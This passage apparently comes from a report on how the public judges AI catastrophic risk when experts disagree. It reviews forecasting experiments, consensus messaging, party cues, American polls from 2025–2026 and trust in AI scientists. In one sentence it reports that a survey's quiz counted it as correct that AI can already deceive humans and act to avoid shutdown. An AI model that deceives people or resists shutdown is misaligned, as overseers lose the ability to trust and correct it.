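Cameron then tested whether the size of the disagreement mattered. In her model, the revised guess is a weighted average:

revised guess = [(1 + *κ* × gap) × own guess + *g* × government forecast + *e* × environmental forecast] / [(1 + *κ* × gap) + *g* + *e*]

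The gap is the distance between the two forecasts, *g* and *e* measure the influence of the two sources, and *κ* measures how much more people rely on their own opinion when the sources disagree. If *κ* were zero, the gap wouldn't matter. Cameron estimated *κ* at about 0.27 per degree, so the students relied more on their own opinions when the forecasts were further apart.

Suppose a student expects 64 degrees and gives each source an influence of 1. If both sources forecast 66.5, her own guess gets a third of the weight and she ends at about 65.7. If they forecast 65.5 and 69.5, her own guess counts for 1 + 0.27 × 4, or about 2.1, which is just over half the total weight, and she again ends at about 65.7. The average forecast was 1 degree higher in the second case, but the disagreement cancelled out the effect of that extra degree.

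Returning to a prior is right when two equally good experts differ from it by the same amount in opposite directions. But both forecasts are above this student's guess, so although the sources disagree about how much warmer it will get, they agree that her guess is too low. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million would make the same mistake if she kept that estimate because two experts disagreed, one saying 2 per cent and the other 20.

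### How sure the students became

Cameron also compared the students with a standard formula for combining forecasts. The formula weights each forecast by its precision, so narrow ranges count for more than wide ones, and adds the precisions to get the precision of the result. By that formula, someone with the students' average ranges would have narrowed the gap between her high and low guesses from 5.6 degrees to about 3. The students' average gap fell only to 5.4.

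Cameron concludes that people use weighted averages but don't strictly follow the formula. But the formula treats the sources as independent, and government scientists and environmental groups probably rely on much of the same climate research. Two sources that differ by four degrees also can't both be as accurate as their narrow ranges imply. The students' caution may therefore have been more reasonable than the formula's answer.

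Women gave both outside sources more weight than men did, but they also went back to their own opinion 80 per cent more strongly for each degree of disagreement between the sources. Students who considered themselves well informed about the environment paid less attention to both sources and were less affected by the gap between them. More conservative students gave less weight to high guesses from either source.

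One exception to the main finding was that women, when revising their low guesses, relied less on their own opinion as the sources disagreed more. Cameron varied the low forecasts less than the others, so this result is weaker, but it suggests that not every kind of disagreement makes people rely more on their own opinion.

The study used a convenience sample of economics students aged 17 to 23, so it can't show how the general public would react. The students also learned afterwards that some of the forecasts were rather extreme. Even so, Cameron points out a political use for the main result. If disagreement makes people ignore experts, a group that dislikes what most experts say can benefit by making experts seem more divided, without having to win the argument.

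### Why the studies found different reactions

Viscusi's and Cameron's findings conflict partly because they define "alarmist" differently. Viscusi counts people as alarmed if they give too much weight to the higher of two estimates. Cameron tests whether the weights people give to outside sources add up to more than one, which would mean they overshoot the evidence. People could therefore be alarmist by his definition but not by hers. The conflict remains, though, because her students gave equal weight to the source with the higher forecasts, so they weren't alarmist by his definition either.

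The surveys also asked different questions. Cameron asked for a forecast, while Viscusi and colleagues asked which certain risk would be as bad as an uncertain one. Someone might believe that the risk in Area A was 175 and still answer 191 because she disliked not knowing. An answer like that looks like a mistaken belief but may only reflect a preference for a sure thing. Viscusi and colleagues also asked about disease, which is more frightening than the warm decade Cameron asked about.

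Disagreement between institutions produced the strongest alarm in Viscusi's surveys, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Cameron's two sources also came from different institutions.

The most promising explanation is that the students had an opinion to fall back on. They had just studied a graph and written down a guess, and people may not like to abandon a guess once they have written it down. The shoppers in Greensboro had never heard of Area A and, apart from the two studies, knew only that it was less risky than where they lived. If people fall back on their own opinion when experts disagree, someone without one has to rely on something else, such as the worst case or the most recent study. An experiment could test this by asking only half of its participants for a guess beforehand.

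On this account, someone who has long thought of AI takeover as science fiction would still think so after hearing Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree, but someone new to the subject might be swayed by whoever spoke last. A newcomer following the news in October 2026 would have heard LeCun's dismissal first and Hinton and Bengio's open letter a day later.

### What people think a dispute means

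People's reactions may also depend on why they think experts disagree. Dieckmann and colleagues (2017), in *Public Perceptions of Expert Disagreement*, asked Americans to explain disputes over 56 forecasts from seven domains. People who had little education or said they knew little about the topic were the most likely to blame incompetent experts. Those who said they knew more tended to blame financial or ideological bias. Better-educated people and those with stronger reasoning skills were the most likely to think experts disagreed because the subject was complex and partly random.

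Each explanation calls for a different response. If the experts are incompetent, a listener can ignore all of them. If they are biased, she should find out who pays them and perhaps discount only one side. If the subject is hard, she can trust the experts' honesty and still doubt that any of them has the answer. The last explanation fits the AI dispute best. But people who feel well informed think of bias more readily, so someone who has read a good deal about AI companies may be too quick to attribute a researcher's opinion to their employer.

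People may accept several explanations for why experts disagree. In *Lay Americans' Views of Why Scientists Disagree with Each Other*, Johnson and Dieckmann (2018) gave 453 people five possible explanations: the complexity of the problem, self-interest, values, competence, and choices of theory and method. On average, people found all five likely. They rated competence and method highest, about equally, and self-interest and values lowest. A person who accepts all five explanations has little guidance on which expert to trust.

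People were less charitable in polls during the mad cow crisis. Aldy and Viscusi report that in September 1996, after the link to human disease had become public, 33 per cent of people said the crisis had greatly damaged the image of science, while 19 per cent said it had improved that image. When asked about the scientists, 29 per cent thought politicians had used them, 27 per cent thought they had caused a scare without understanding what was going on, and 21 per cent called them unreliable.

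Beebe and colleagues (2019), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, questioned 3,367 people, including climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists and non-experts. Compared with the non-experts, the climate experts saw less disagreement about climate change and less bias in the research, and they thought that more of the disagreement concerned policy than science. This is probably both because they know their field better and because they are defending it.

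The astrophysicists in the study worked on cosmic rays, a field with more uncertainty and bigger gaps in its data than climate science. They were more willing than the climate scientists to acknowledge disagreement and to accept that the same data could have several valid interpretations. They were also slower to dismiss someone with an unusual view as a non-expert. Research on catastrophic AI risk resembles their field more than the settled parts of climate science, so people who learned about expert disagreement from climate change may misread disagreement among AI risk experts.

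### What happens when experts agree

The best evidence on consensus messages comes from climate change, where the main facts are settled. Većkalov and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*, tested two messages on 10,527 people. One gave the share of climate scientists who agree that human-caused climate change is happening. The other added that scientists also agree it is a crisis.

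The first message corrected people's idea of what scientists think, with an effect of *d* = 0.47. Here, *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. If answers follow a bell curve, 0.47 means the average person who saw the message gave a higher figure than about 68 per cent of those who didn't. The effect on people's own beliefs about climate change was at most 0.10, which corresponds to about 54 per cent. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, and adding the word "crisis" made no difference.

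People learned what the experts thought, but their own views changed only a little. This may be partly because many had already heard the message, which had more effect on people who were less familiar with it. It also had more effect on those who most underestimated the experts' agreement, including people who distrusted climate scientists. These results suggest that consensus messages are harmless and mildly useful, but not a quick way to change votes.

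In a survey experiment with 2,545 Americans, Orchinik and colleagues (2024, *Learning from and about Scientists*) found that news of a consensus changed people's opinions of climate scientists as well as of the climate. Up to about 40 per cent of the message's effect on belief came from people seeing the scientists as more credible, especially as more skilled. It is reasonable to infer skill from agreement. If a hundred people measure a table separately and 97 get the same length, those 97 probably know how to measure.

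The same inference should work in reverse, so a message that AI researchers are divided may lower people's confidence in all of them. People may be right to conclude that AI researchers are poor judges of catastrophic risk, but they would be wrong to extend that conclusion to researchers' judgments of what a current model can do.

In a survey experiment, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014) found that even a modest amount of scientific disagreement reduced Americans' support for environmental policy (*Perceptions of Scientific Dissent Undermine Public Support for Environmental Policy*). Together with the 27-country test, this suggests that dissent might lower support more than news of agreement raises it. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in policies, countries and questions.

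News reports can create an impression of dissent by quoting one expert from each side. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) ran experiments to test whether telling readers how many experts hold each view is enough to correct this. All participants saw how many experts on a panel supported each side of an issue, and some also read comments from two experts who disagreed.

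The people who read the comments saw less agreement among the experts in general, and they distinguished less clearly between issues on which the panel was nearly unanimous and issues on which it was split. On the nearly unanimous issues, they were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. Two comments given equal space affected their judgement even though they had the exact numbers, evidently because people find it hard to treat a quotation as one opinion out of a hundred.

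Inviting one guest from each side represents the dispute over AI more fairly than the one over climate change, at least on the overall size of the risk. It is still misleading if one guest thinks AI is harmless and the other thinks catastrophe is almost certain, because most experts hold neither view. A presenter could reduce the damage by starting with a claim that both guests accept.

### Experiments on AI

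None of the studies above involved AI, so applying their findings to it means extrapolating. Studies of messages about AI risk give some further clues, but most tested only one message at a time.

*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms, such as bias, or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more throughout.

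This answers a common complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems. It also shows that a short, one-sided message about catastrophe can change what people say, at least immediately afterwards. It can't show how they would respond if the next headline quoted LeCun. Cameron's model suggests that much would depend on whether they already had an opinion. Which message came last also mattered a lot in the Greensboro survey.

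An informal poll by AI Impacts came closer to a debate. It showed about 570 people arguments that AI could threaten humanity's existence and asked how their estimates of the risk changed. The appeal to expert opinion was the least persuasive argument. After seeing a list of counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate than raised it.

The second result doesn't fit the idea that people who hear both sides move toward the worst case. But it is an imperfect test of that idea, because people read a list of objections rather than a rival expert's lower estimate. The objections may also have been new to people who had just read the case for worrying, in which case the last message would again have had more influence.

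Anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has just seen, could also explain the first result. Someone who starts at 20 per cent and learns that the median researcher says 5 may well lower her estimate, even if the message describes 5 per cent as frighteningly high. If she trusts the researchers, she is right to lower it. The argument would then have failed to raise her estimate because she took the experts seriously, so the result would not count against expert opinion as a cue.

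Anchoring and ordinary learning would move people in the same direction in that case, so we can't tell them apart by the direction of the change. A better test would also show some people a number unrelated to experts. If it moved them just as much as the experts' number moved others, people would be reacting to the number itself rather than to the experts.

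## Party positions as a cue on AI

A voter who can't decide whether Geoffrey Hinton or Yann LeCun is right about AI risk can follow a political party's position instead. This is sensible on many issues, since someone who has agreed with a party about taxes and schools for twenty years can expect to agree with it about a farm bill she hasn't read. Following a party is harder on AI, partly because the parties haven't settled on a position and partly because sharing a party's values doesn't help a voter judge how likely a catastrophe is.

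### What a party's position tells a voter

A party cue mostly conveys shared values. It also conveys some expert judgement indirectly, because party leaders usually consult experts before taking a position. A voter who follows the party is relying on experts she didn't choose and probably couldn't name.

A listener's confidence in a recommendation should be ½ + *k* × (*c* − ½), where *c* is how sure she is that the speaker shares her interests and *k* is how likely she thinks it is that the speaker knows the answer. Suppose a voter is 90 per cent sure that her party shares her interests, so *c* is 0.9. If the party recommends a tax on companies that replace workers with machines, she might think its leaders very likely know whether people like her would gain. If *k* is 0.9, her confidence should rise from 50 to 86 per cent. If the party recommends a treaty to keep AI under human control,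 she has little reason to think its leaders know whether the treaty would work. If *k* is 0.2, her confidence should rise only to 58 per cent.

Party leaders may already favour an AI policy when they look for an expert who supports it. Because experts disagree about AI, leaders will find one whichever policy they favour, so finding one is no evidence that the policy is right.

A party's position on a bill also combines several judgements. A party may oppose slowing AI down because it thinks the danger is small, because it thinks a slowdown wouldn't help, or because it thinks a slowdown would do too much harm. In the United States, people often describe that harm as losing to China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a Politico poll from September in which 63 per cent of Americans said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were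 split on whether slowing down to reduce that risk was acceptable if it perhaps meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Someone who hears only that Republicans oppose a slowdown can't tell whether they think AI is safe.

### Do party cues crowd out arguments?

Two experiments by John Bullock, published in 2011 as *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, tested whether people stop listening to arguments once they know where their party stands. Bullock gave people substantial information about a policy and varied which party supported it. Their opinions depended on the policy's content at least as much as on the party cue, and the cue didn't seem to make them think less about the policy. His conclusion is only moderately optimistic, because he notes that people rarely have that much information.

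Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope's *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019) is less reassuring. Because Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as the minimum wage, Barber and Pope could truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Strong Republicans, people who knew little about politics, and people who called themselves conservative were among those most likely to follow him in either direction. This counts against the idea that party cues work by conveying shared values, since a conservative who moves left because Trump did is not using his position to find the policy that suits conservatives.

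The two results are easier to reconcile than they look, because Barber and Pope gave people a leader's name and a short description of a policy, while Bullock gave them much more to read.

Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand (2023) tested whether knowing a party leader's position weakens the effect of an argument. They used 48 persuasive messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans, some of whom learned that their party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leaders' positions influenced people, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments had about as much effect on people who knew that their leader disagreed as on people who didn't.

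Suppose an argument for testing AI models raises support by 5 percentage points on its own, and a leader's opposition lowers it by 8. If the two effects add together, support falls by 3 points when people hear both. If the leader's opposition made people ignore the argument, support would fall by the full 8. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's results fit the first pattern. A Republican who knows that Trump dismisses warnings about AI may therefore still learn from a good argument for taking them seriously, but end up less worried than before.

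Another experiment compared the opinions of scientists with those of fellow partisans on nuclear power. Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI than climate change is, because only 65 per cent of scientists in the survey the experiment relied on favoured building more plants. The researchers asked 1,634 Americans to guess what share of one group supported expanding nuclear energy, showed them the real figure and asked them to guess again. The group was either scientists, supporters of the participant's own party or supporters of the other party.

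People who saw the scientists' figure raised their guesses by about 9 points more than the others, although conservatives raised theirs less. Seeing their own party's figure had a negative effect of about 7 points. The researchers thought that mentioning party might have backfired, but the figure may simply have informed people. In a 2022 Gallup poll, only 39 per cent of Democrats favoured nuclear energy, so a Democrat who lowered a guess of 50 per cent was right to do so.

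Nobody in the experiment saw both a scientific figure and a partisan one, so the experiment can't show which would have more influence if they conflicted. It also tested the views of ordinary supporters, while a party cue normally comes from leaders. The researchers' analyses give conflicting results on whether raising people's estimates of scientific support was associated with liking nuclear power more or less. The experiment is therefore weak evidence either way about a dispute like the one over AI.

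### Politicians who leave the party line

A party label can also mislead people about what a particular politician thinks. In *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (2013), Logan Dancey and Geoffrey Sheagley used a 2006 survey to check whether Americans knew how their senators had voted on seven prominent issues. People interested in politics were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party, but also the most likely to be wrong when a senator voted against it. They knew enough about the parties to expect senators to follow the party position, while less interested people were more likely to have no idea how their senators had voted.

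People who guess a senator's position from the party label are rarely wrong on issues where the parties are united. If 95 of 100 senators follow the party line, the guess will be wrong for five of them. If only 60 do, it will be wrong for 40.

Prominent Republicans disagree about AI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has said that AI works against the working man. David Sacks, the investor whom Trump put in charge of AI policy, wanted to remove as much red tape as possible so that American AI companies would win. Steve Bannon, a Trump ally, and Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, have both called for federal action on AI. The attentive voters in Dancey and Sheagley's study would probably misidentify Hawley's position.

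### Is there a party line on AI?

Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, but the gap has closed. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, describe Pew Research Center surveys that asked people whether they were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. In 2023, 59 per cent of Republicans and 46 per cent of Democrats said they were. By June 2025, the figures were 50 and 51 per cent.

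By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The table compares it with Pew's result and with figures from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll and *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters.

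| Opinion | Source and date | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop, June 2025 | 51% | 50% |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% |
| AI risks are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% |
| AI is developing too quickly | Labow, 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% |
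| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters/Ipsos, six days to 5 October 2026 | 80% | 61% |
| There is a high risk that AI's growth leads to human extinction | ABC News, published 21 October 2026 | 40% | 24% |

Despite these gaps, most Republicans wanted more regulation and thought AI was moving too fast. Trump, their party's leader, has instead called warnings about AI a hoax and opposes slowing its development. NBC found in March that most voters preferred neither party on AI, and Politico found in May that Trump's voters favoured oversight.

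The parties' supporters switched positions on AI after Trump returned to the White House in 2025, as one would expect if people were following their leaders. But people may also worry less about a technology when their own side is in charge of it. In a Pew survey from March 2025, 54 per cent of Republicans and 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. Few respondents can have compared American and European AI law, so many were probably saying which government they liked.

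Opinions of AI companies have divided in a similar way. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2026, OpenAI's reputation score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from a gap of 1 point in 2024. The gaps for Meta and Nvidia also widened. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point, although the company had infuriated the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Republicans took all their opinions of AI companies from Trump, Anthropic should have had one of the largest gaps, but many Republicans may not have known about the dispute.

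People can follow a leader's position only if they know what it is, and Trump's position on AI was unclear to many Republicans. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77 per cent of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, 23 per cent disapproved and almost none were unsure. But 42 per cent were unsure whether they approved of his handling of AI. When asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42 per cent of Republicans said innovation, 28 per cent said safety and 30 per cent didn't know. Some Republicans who wanted safety to come first may therefore have thought they were agreeing with him.

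The Democrats were no clearer. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes them as stressing the issue's urgency without agreeing on what to do. In a *New York Times*/Siena poll, voters were about evenly divided over which party to trust on AI, with 42 per cent choosing the Republicans and 40 per cent the Democrats. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a significant lead.

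Much of the apparent trust disappears when pollsters let people choose neither party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten thought neither would.

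Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted neither party on AI or were unsure, compared with 20 per cent on immigration and 26 per cent on jobs and the economy.

### What people think when the names are missing

Knowing what people think without a party cue helps show how much the cue adds. In *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies and showed them unattributed statements about AI by five well-known people.

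| Speaker | What the statement said, in brief | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | AI's builders must exercise moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms workers and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will speed up science and improve lives | 38% |
| David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser | The US must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | Developing AI is a moral obligation | 32% |

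The pope's statement had an advantage, since it is hard to disagree that people should exercise moral judgement. The comparison between the two Republicans is more interesting. Hawley's statement did better than Sacks's among voters as a whole, although Sacks spoke for the White House. But 44 per cent of voters neither agreed nor disagreed with Sacks. These voters had no firm opinion on the administration's approach, and a party cue might move them.

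The survey can't show how much knowing the speaker would change respondents' views, because none of them saw the statements with names attached. Showing the names to half the respondents would have measured each speaker's effect on people from each party.

Toscano and Stone also ran an experiment on candidates. They asked voters whether a particular position would make them more or less likely to support a candidate in their district in 2026. The computer picked the candidate's party at random, along with one of three positions:

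- making AI companies liable for harm to children
- limiting the states' power to regulate AI
- speeding up permits for power plants that supply AI data centres

Each person considered a candidate with one party and one position, both assigned at random. Differences between the groups should therefore reflect the candidate's party and position rather than the kind of person who answered.

Candidates who supported liability gained support among both Trump's voters and those of Kamala Harris, his Democratic opponent in 2024. Supporting limits on state regulation hurt Republican candidates even among Republican-leaning voters in the 17 states where Trump did best, but helped them among Republican-leaning voters in the states where he did worst.

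Trump had signed an order in favour of a "minimally burdensome" national policy, after Republican leaders twice failed to get Congress to stop states from regulating AI. So in his strongest states, candidates would have lost support by agreeing with him. But the question included only the candidate's position, not Trump's. Barber and Pope's results suggest that some of his supporters would have answered differently if they had known what he wanted.

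The institute has campaigned against limits on state regulation, so it had an interest in the result, although it says it tried to word the questions neutrally. Its conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes goes further than its data, given what it found among Republicans in Democratic states. Toscano and Stone themselves advise caution about people's reports of how they would vote. In a real election, voters would also consider the candidate's opponent and other issues, such as petrol prices.

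Other polls point in the same general direction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found in September that 71 per cent of respondents preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails on AI.

Most of these questions were about ordinary harms. Toscano and Stone came closest to catastrophic risk when they asked whether a company should face major fines if its AI went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 69 per cent of voters said it should. Those voters wanted the company penalised for such an accident, but their answer is little evidence of how likely they thought it was.

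### After the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump met the heads of several technology companies at the White House. He announced that they had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, and argued that AI companies should regulate themselves. The agreement set no penalty for breaking the principles.

The accord was an ambiguous party cue. A Republican could take it to mean that the companies had the problem under control, or that the danger was so serious that even Trump, who had called the warnings a hoax earlier that month, wanted audits.

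Republican voters became more favourable towards AI in early October, but they may not have been following him. Navigator Research measured the share of people with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable one. Among Republicans, this figure rose from −1 in September to +15 in the first five days of October, close to its December 2025 level of +17. In September, AI company leaders were calling for a slowdown and warnings about AI filled the news, so opinion may have recovered simply because that news had passed.

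The accord probably can't account for the whole change, because 59 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the meeting and the order Trump signed that day. If that share was the same among Republicans, and only the other 41 per cent reacted, their opinion would have had to move by 39 points to shift the overall Republican figure by 16. Opinion also improved by 10 points among Americans as a whole. If Republicans were two-fifths of the sample, everyone else must have moved by about 6 points, and most of those people were not taking cues from Trump.

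People can come to view AI more favourably without thinking it less dangerous or wanting fewer rules. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which began the day after the accord, 61 per cent of Republican voters still wanted stricter regulation, and a third of Republicans said the administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough. Without answers to the same questions from before the accord, it is impossible to tell whether these figures had fallen, but Trump had not persuaded most of his party's voters that self-regulation was enough.

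The Democrats won the midterm elections in November. CBS News (2026) attributes the Republicans' losses to economic issues, so the result is weak evidence of what voters wanted on AI. All of these polls predate the election, so they can't show whether losing it changed Republicans' minds.

### Why the parties have not divided further

Parties usually like issues that divide voters because they give people a reason to vote. AI may not serve this purpose well. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They wrote three political statements about automation and AI. An optimistic one promised policies to promote the technology, a pessimistic one promised to protect workers from it, and a balanced one promised both. Each person read one statement or none, then answered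 policy questions and chose whether to sign a petition.

Among people who read no statement, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But the optimistic and balanced statements reduced people's willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. People who read that AI will bring new jobs have less to protest about, and those who read that nobody knows what will happen may decide to wait.

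The statements also brought people's views closer together. Those who began with a favourable view of the technology reacted more to the pessimistic statement, and those who began with an unfavourable view reacted more to the optimistic one.

Battiston and colleagues think this helps to explain why parties said so little about AI. But the statements were fictitious and not attributed to any real leader, so people heard political arguments without a familiar party cue. A speech by Trump might have divided them. The statements were also about jobs. An argument about extinction might frighten people into signing a petition, or it might seem too remote to bother with.

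Lawmakers also had reasons to cooperate at first. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, found broad support from both parties, even for some regulation, in a survey and in four case studies. The survey was emailed to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. The case studies covered AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022.

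Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set the parties against each other: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing area of policy it falls under. Early AI laws could avoid all four. A legislator worried about biased hiring software, for example, might present it as consumer protection in one state and civil rights in another, whichever was less likely to cause conflict. The researchers call this "subsystem shopping". It helped that legislators from both parties were willing to listen to academics, and that neither party had yet told its members what to think.

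The evidence probably overstates agreement between the parties. Fewer than 2 per cent of the legislators replied, and the case studies covered only bills that passed, which are more likely than failed ones to have had support from both parties. Jacobson and colleagues also found that cooperation became harder as lobbyists organised and as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already disagreed.

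The ABC News poll fits this account. It found that 66 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, a gap of 30 points on a subject the parties have fought over for generations. The gap was 16 points for the risk of human extinction and 13 points for the risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI, an issue neither party has traditionally campaigned on.

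Politicians could also campaign on beliefs about AI's economic effects. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey in which Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada who would gain and who would lose from AI, then sorted them into four groups by their answers. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to slow or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and other help for workers to adapt. These beliefs already lined up with people's politics, so a politician who campaigned on them would be appealing to an existing divide.

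Catastrophic risk is less obviously a left-wing or right-wing concern. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. The remedies are more obviously partisan, because they involve regulation, international treaties and competition with China. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that Democratic and Republican elected officials in towns and counties expected broadly similar effects from AI but differed much more over policy.

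Even those differences can shrink. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of officials who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and officials of both parties could try it.

If the parties take opposite sides, their cues will become clearer, as in Levendusky's experiments, but will not be a better guide to the danger. A party that opposes AI rules because it dislikes regulation, or supports them because it distrusts big companies, would take the same position whether the chance of catastrophe was 2 per cent or 20. A voter could not learn from such parties whether she needs the rules, though she could learn a good deal about who would pay for them.

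## Whom the public trusts on AI and what those speakers want

A voter who gets no clear guidance from a party can listen directly to scientists, company leaders, journalists and campaigners. She then has to decide whom to trust, which depends partly on what each stands to gain.

### How Americans rate AI scientists

Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared American adults' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. People rated each group from 1 to 5 on 13 items covering credibility, prudence, freedom from bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. The table shows some of the average scores, and higher scores are always more favourable. The climate figures come from November 2023 and the others from February 2025.

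| Item | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |
| Average of all 13 items | 2.97 | 3.26 | 3.30 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the low overall rating of AI scientists mainly to the belief that their work is causing unintended consequences. That item did get the lowest score, but AI scientists trailed scientists in general by slightly more on trustworthiness and personal benefit, and by much less on competence. Americans seem to doubt AI scientists' motives more than their knowledge, although on catastrophic risk there is more reason to doubt their knowledge.

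People can give AI scientists low scores and still believe warnings about AI. Someone who found Geoffrey Hinton completely convincing would probably say that AI science has unintended consequences, and so give AI scientists a low score. Respondents rated AI scientists as a single group, so the survey can't show whether people trust a professor who warns about AI more than an engineer who builds it.

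Opinions of AI scientists depended little on politics. In 2025 liberals rated them only 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, compared with 0.85 points for scientists in general and, in 2023, 1.32 points for climate scientists. The gap seems to be small mainly because liberals, who usually think well of scientists, think less well of AI scientists. If liberals and conservatives are about equally numerous, and moderates' ratings fell by the average amount, liberals rated AI scientists about 0.6 points below scientists in general, while conservatives rated the two about the same.

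News coverage may be another reason. Ideology and choice of news sources together explained 49 per cent of the variation in ratings of climate scientists, but only 7 per cent for AI scientists. People who watched more Fox News rated climate scientists and scientists in general lower. In 2025 their ratings of AI scientists were not clearly lower, perhaps because the channel had no consistent line on them.

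These findings date from before Democrats became clearly more worried about AI than Republicans, so the political gap may have changed since. The low ratings barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even as more Americans started using AI, which makes unfamiliarity a less likely explanation for them.

### Trust in companies, journalists and others

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. When asked whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, people most often chose university AI researchers, international bodies, non-profit AI researchers, and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody.

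Respondents were also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations took the top three places, and the companies themselves came fourth. This doesn't quite measure trust in government as a source of information, because a person can want a regulator to have the final say and still doubt what politicians tell her about AI.

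The survey also included a quiz about what AI can already do. People with low scores trusted company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. Among those with high scores, 26 per cent trusted nobody. These results don't establish that knowledge makes people wary of companies, because the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who accept worrying claims about AI were therefore more likely to score high. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, published the results.

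Still, the order people chose is a sensible rule of thumb because it puts researchers without a product to sell ahead of those with one.

### Does it matter who delivers the message?

By giving people the same message from different sources, experiments can test whether people listen more to the speakers they say they trust. Asking people whom they trust doesn't reveal this.

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran an experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings, while others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. Each text attributed its figures to either scientific work or a news article, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

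The good news raised ratings by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The bad news lowered them by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news. The source clearly affected only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many outcomes tested, that result could easily be chance.

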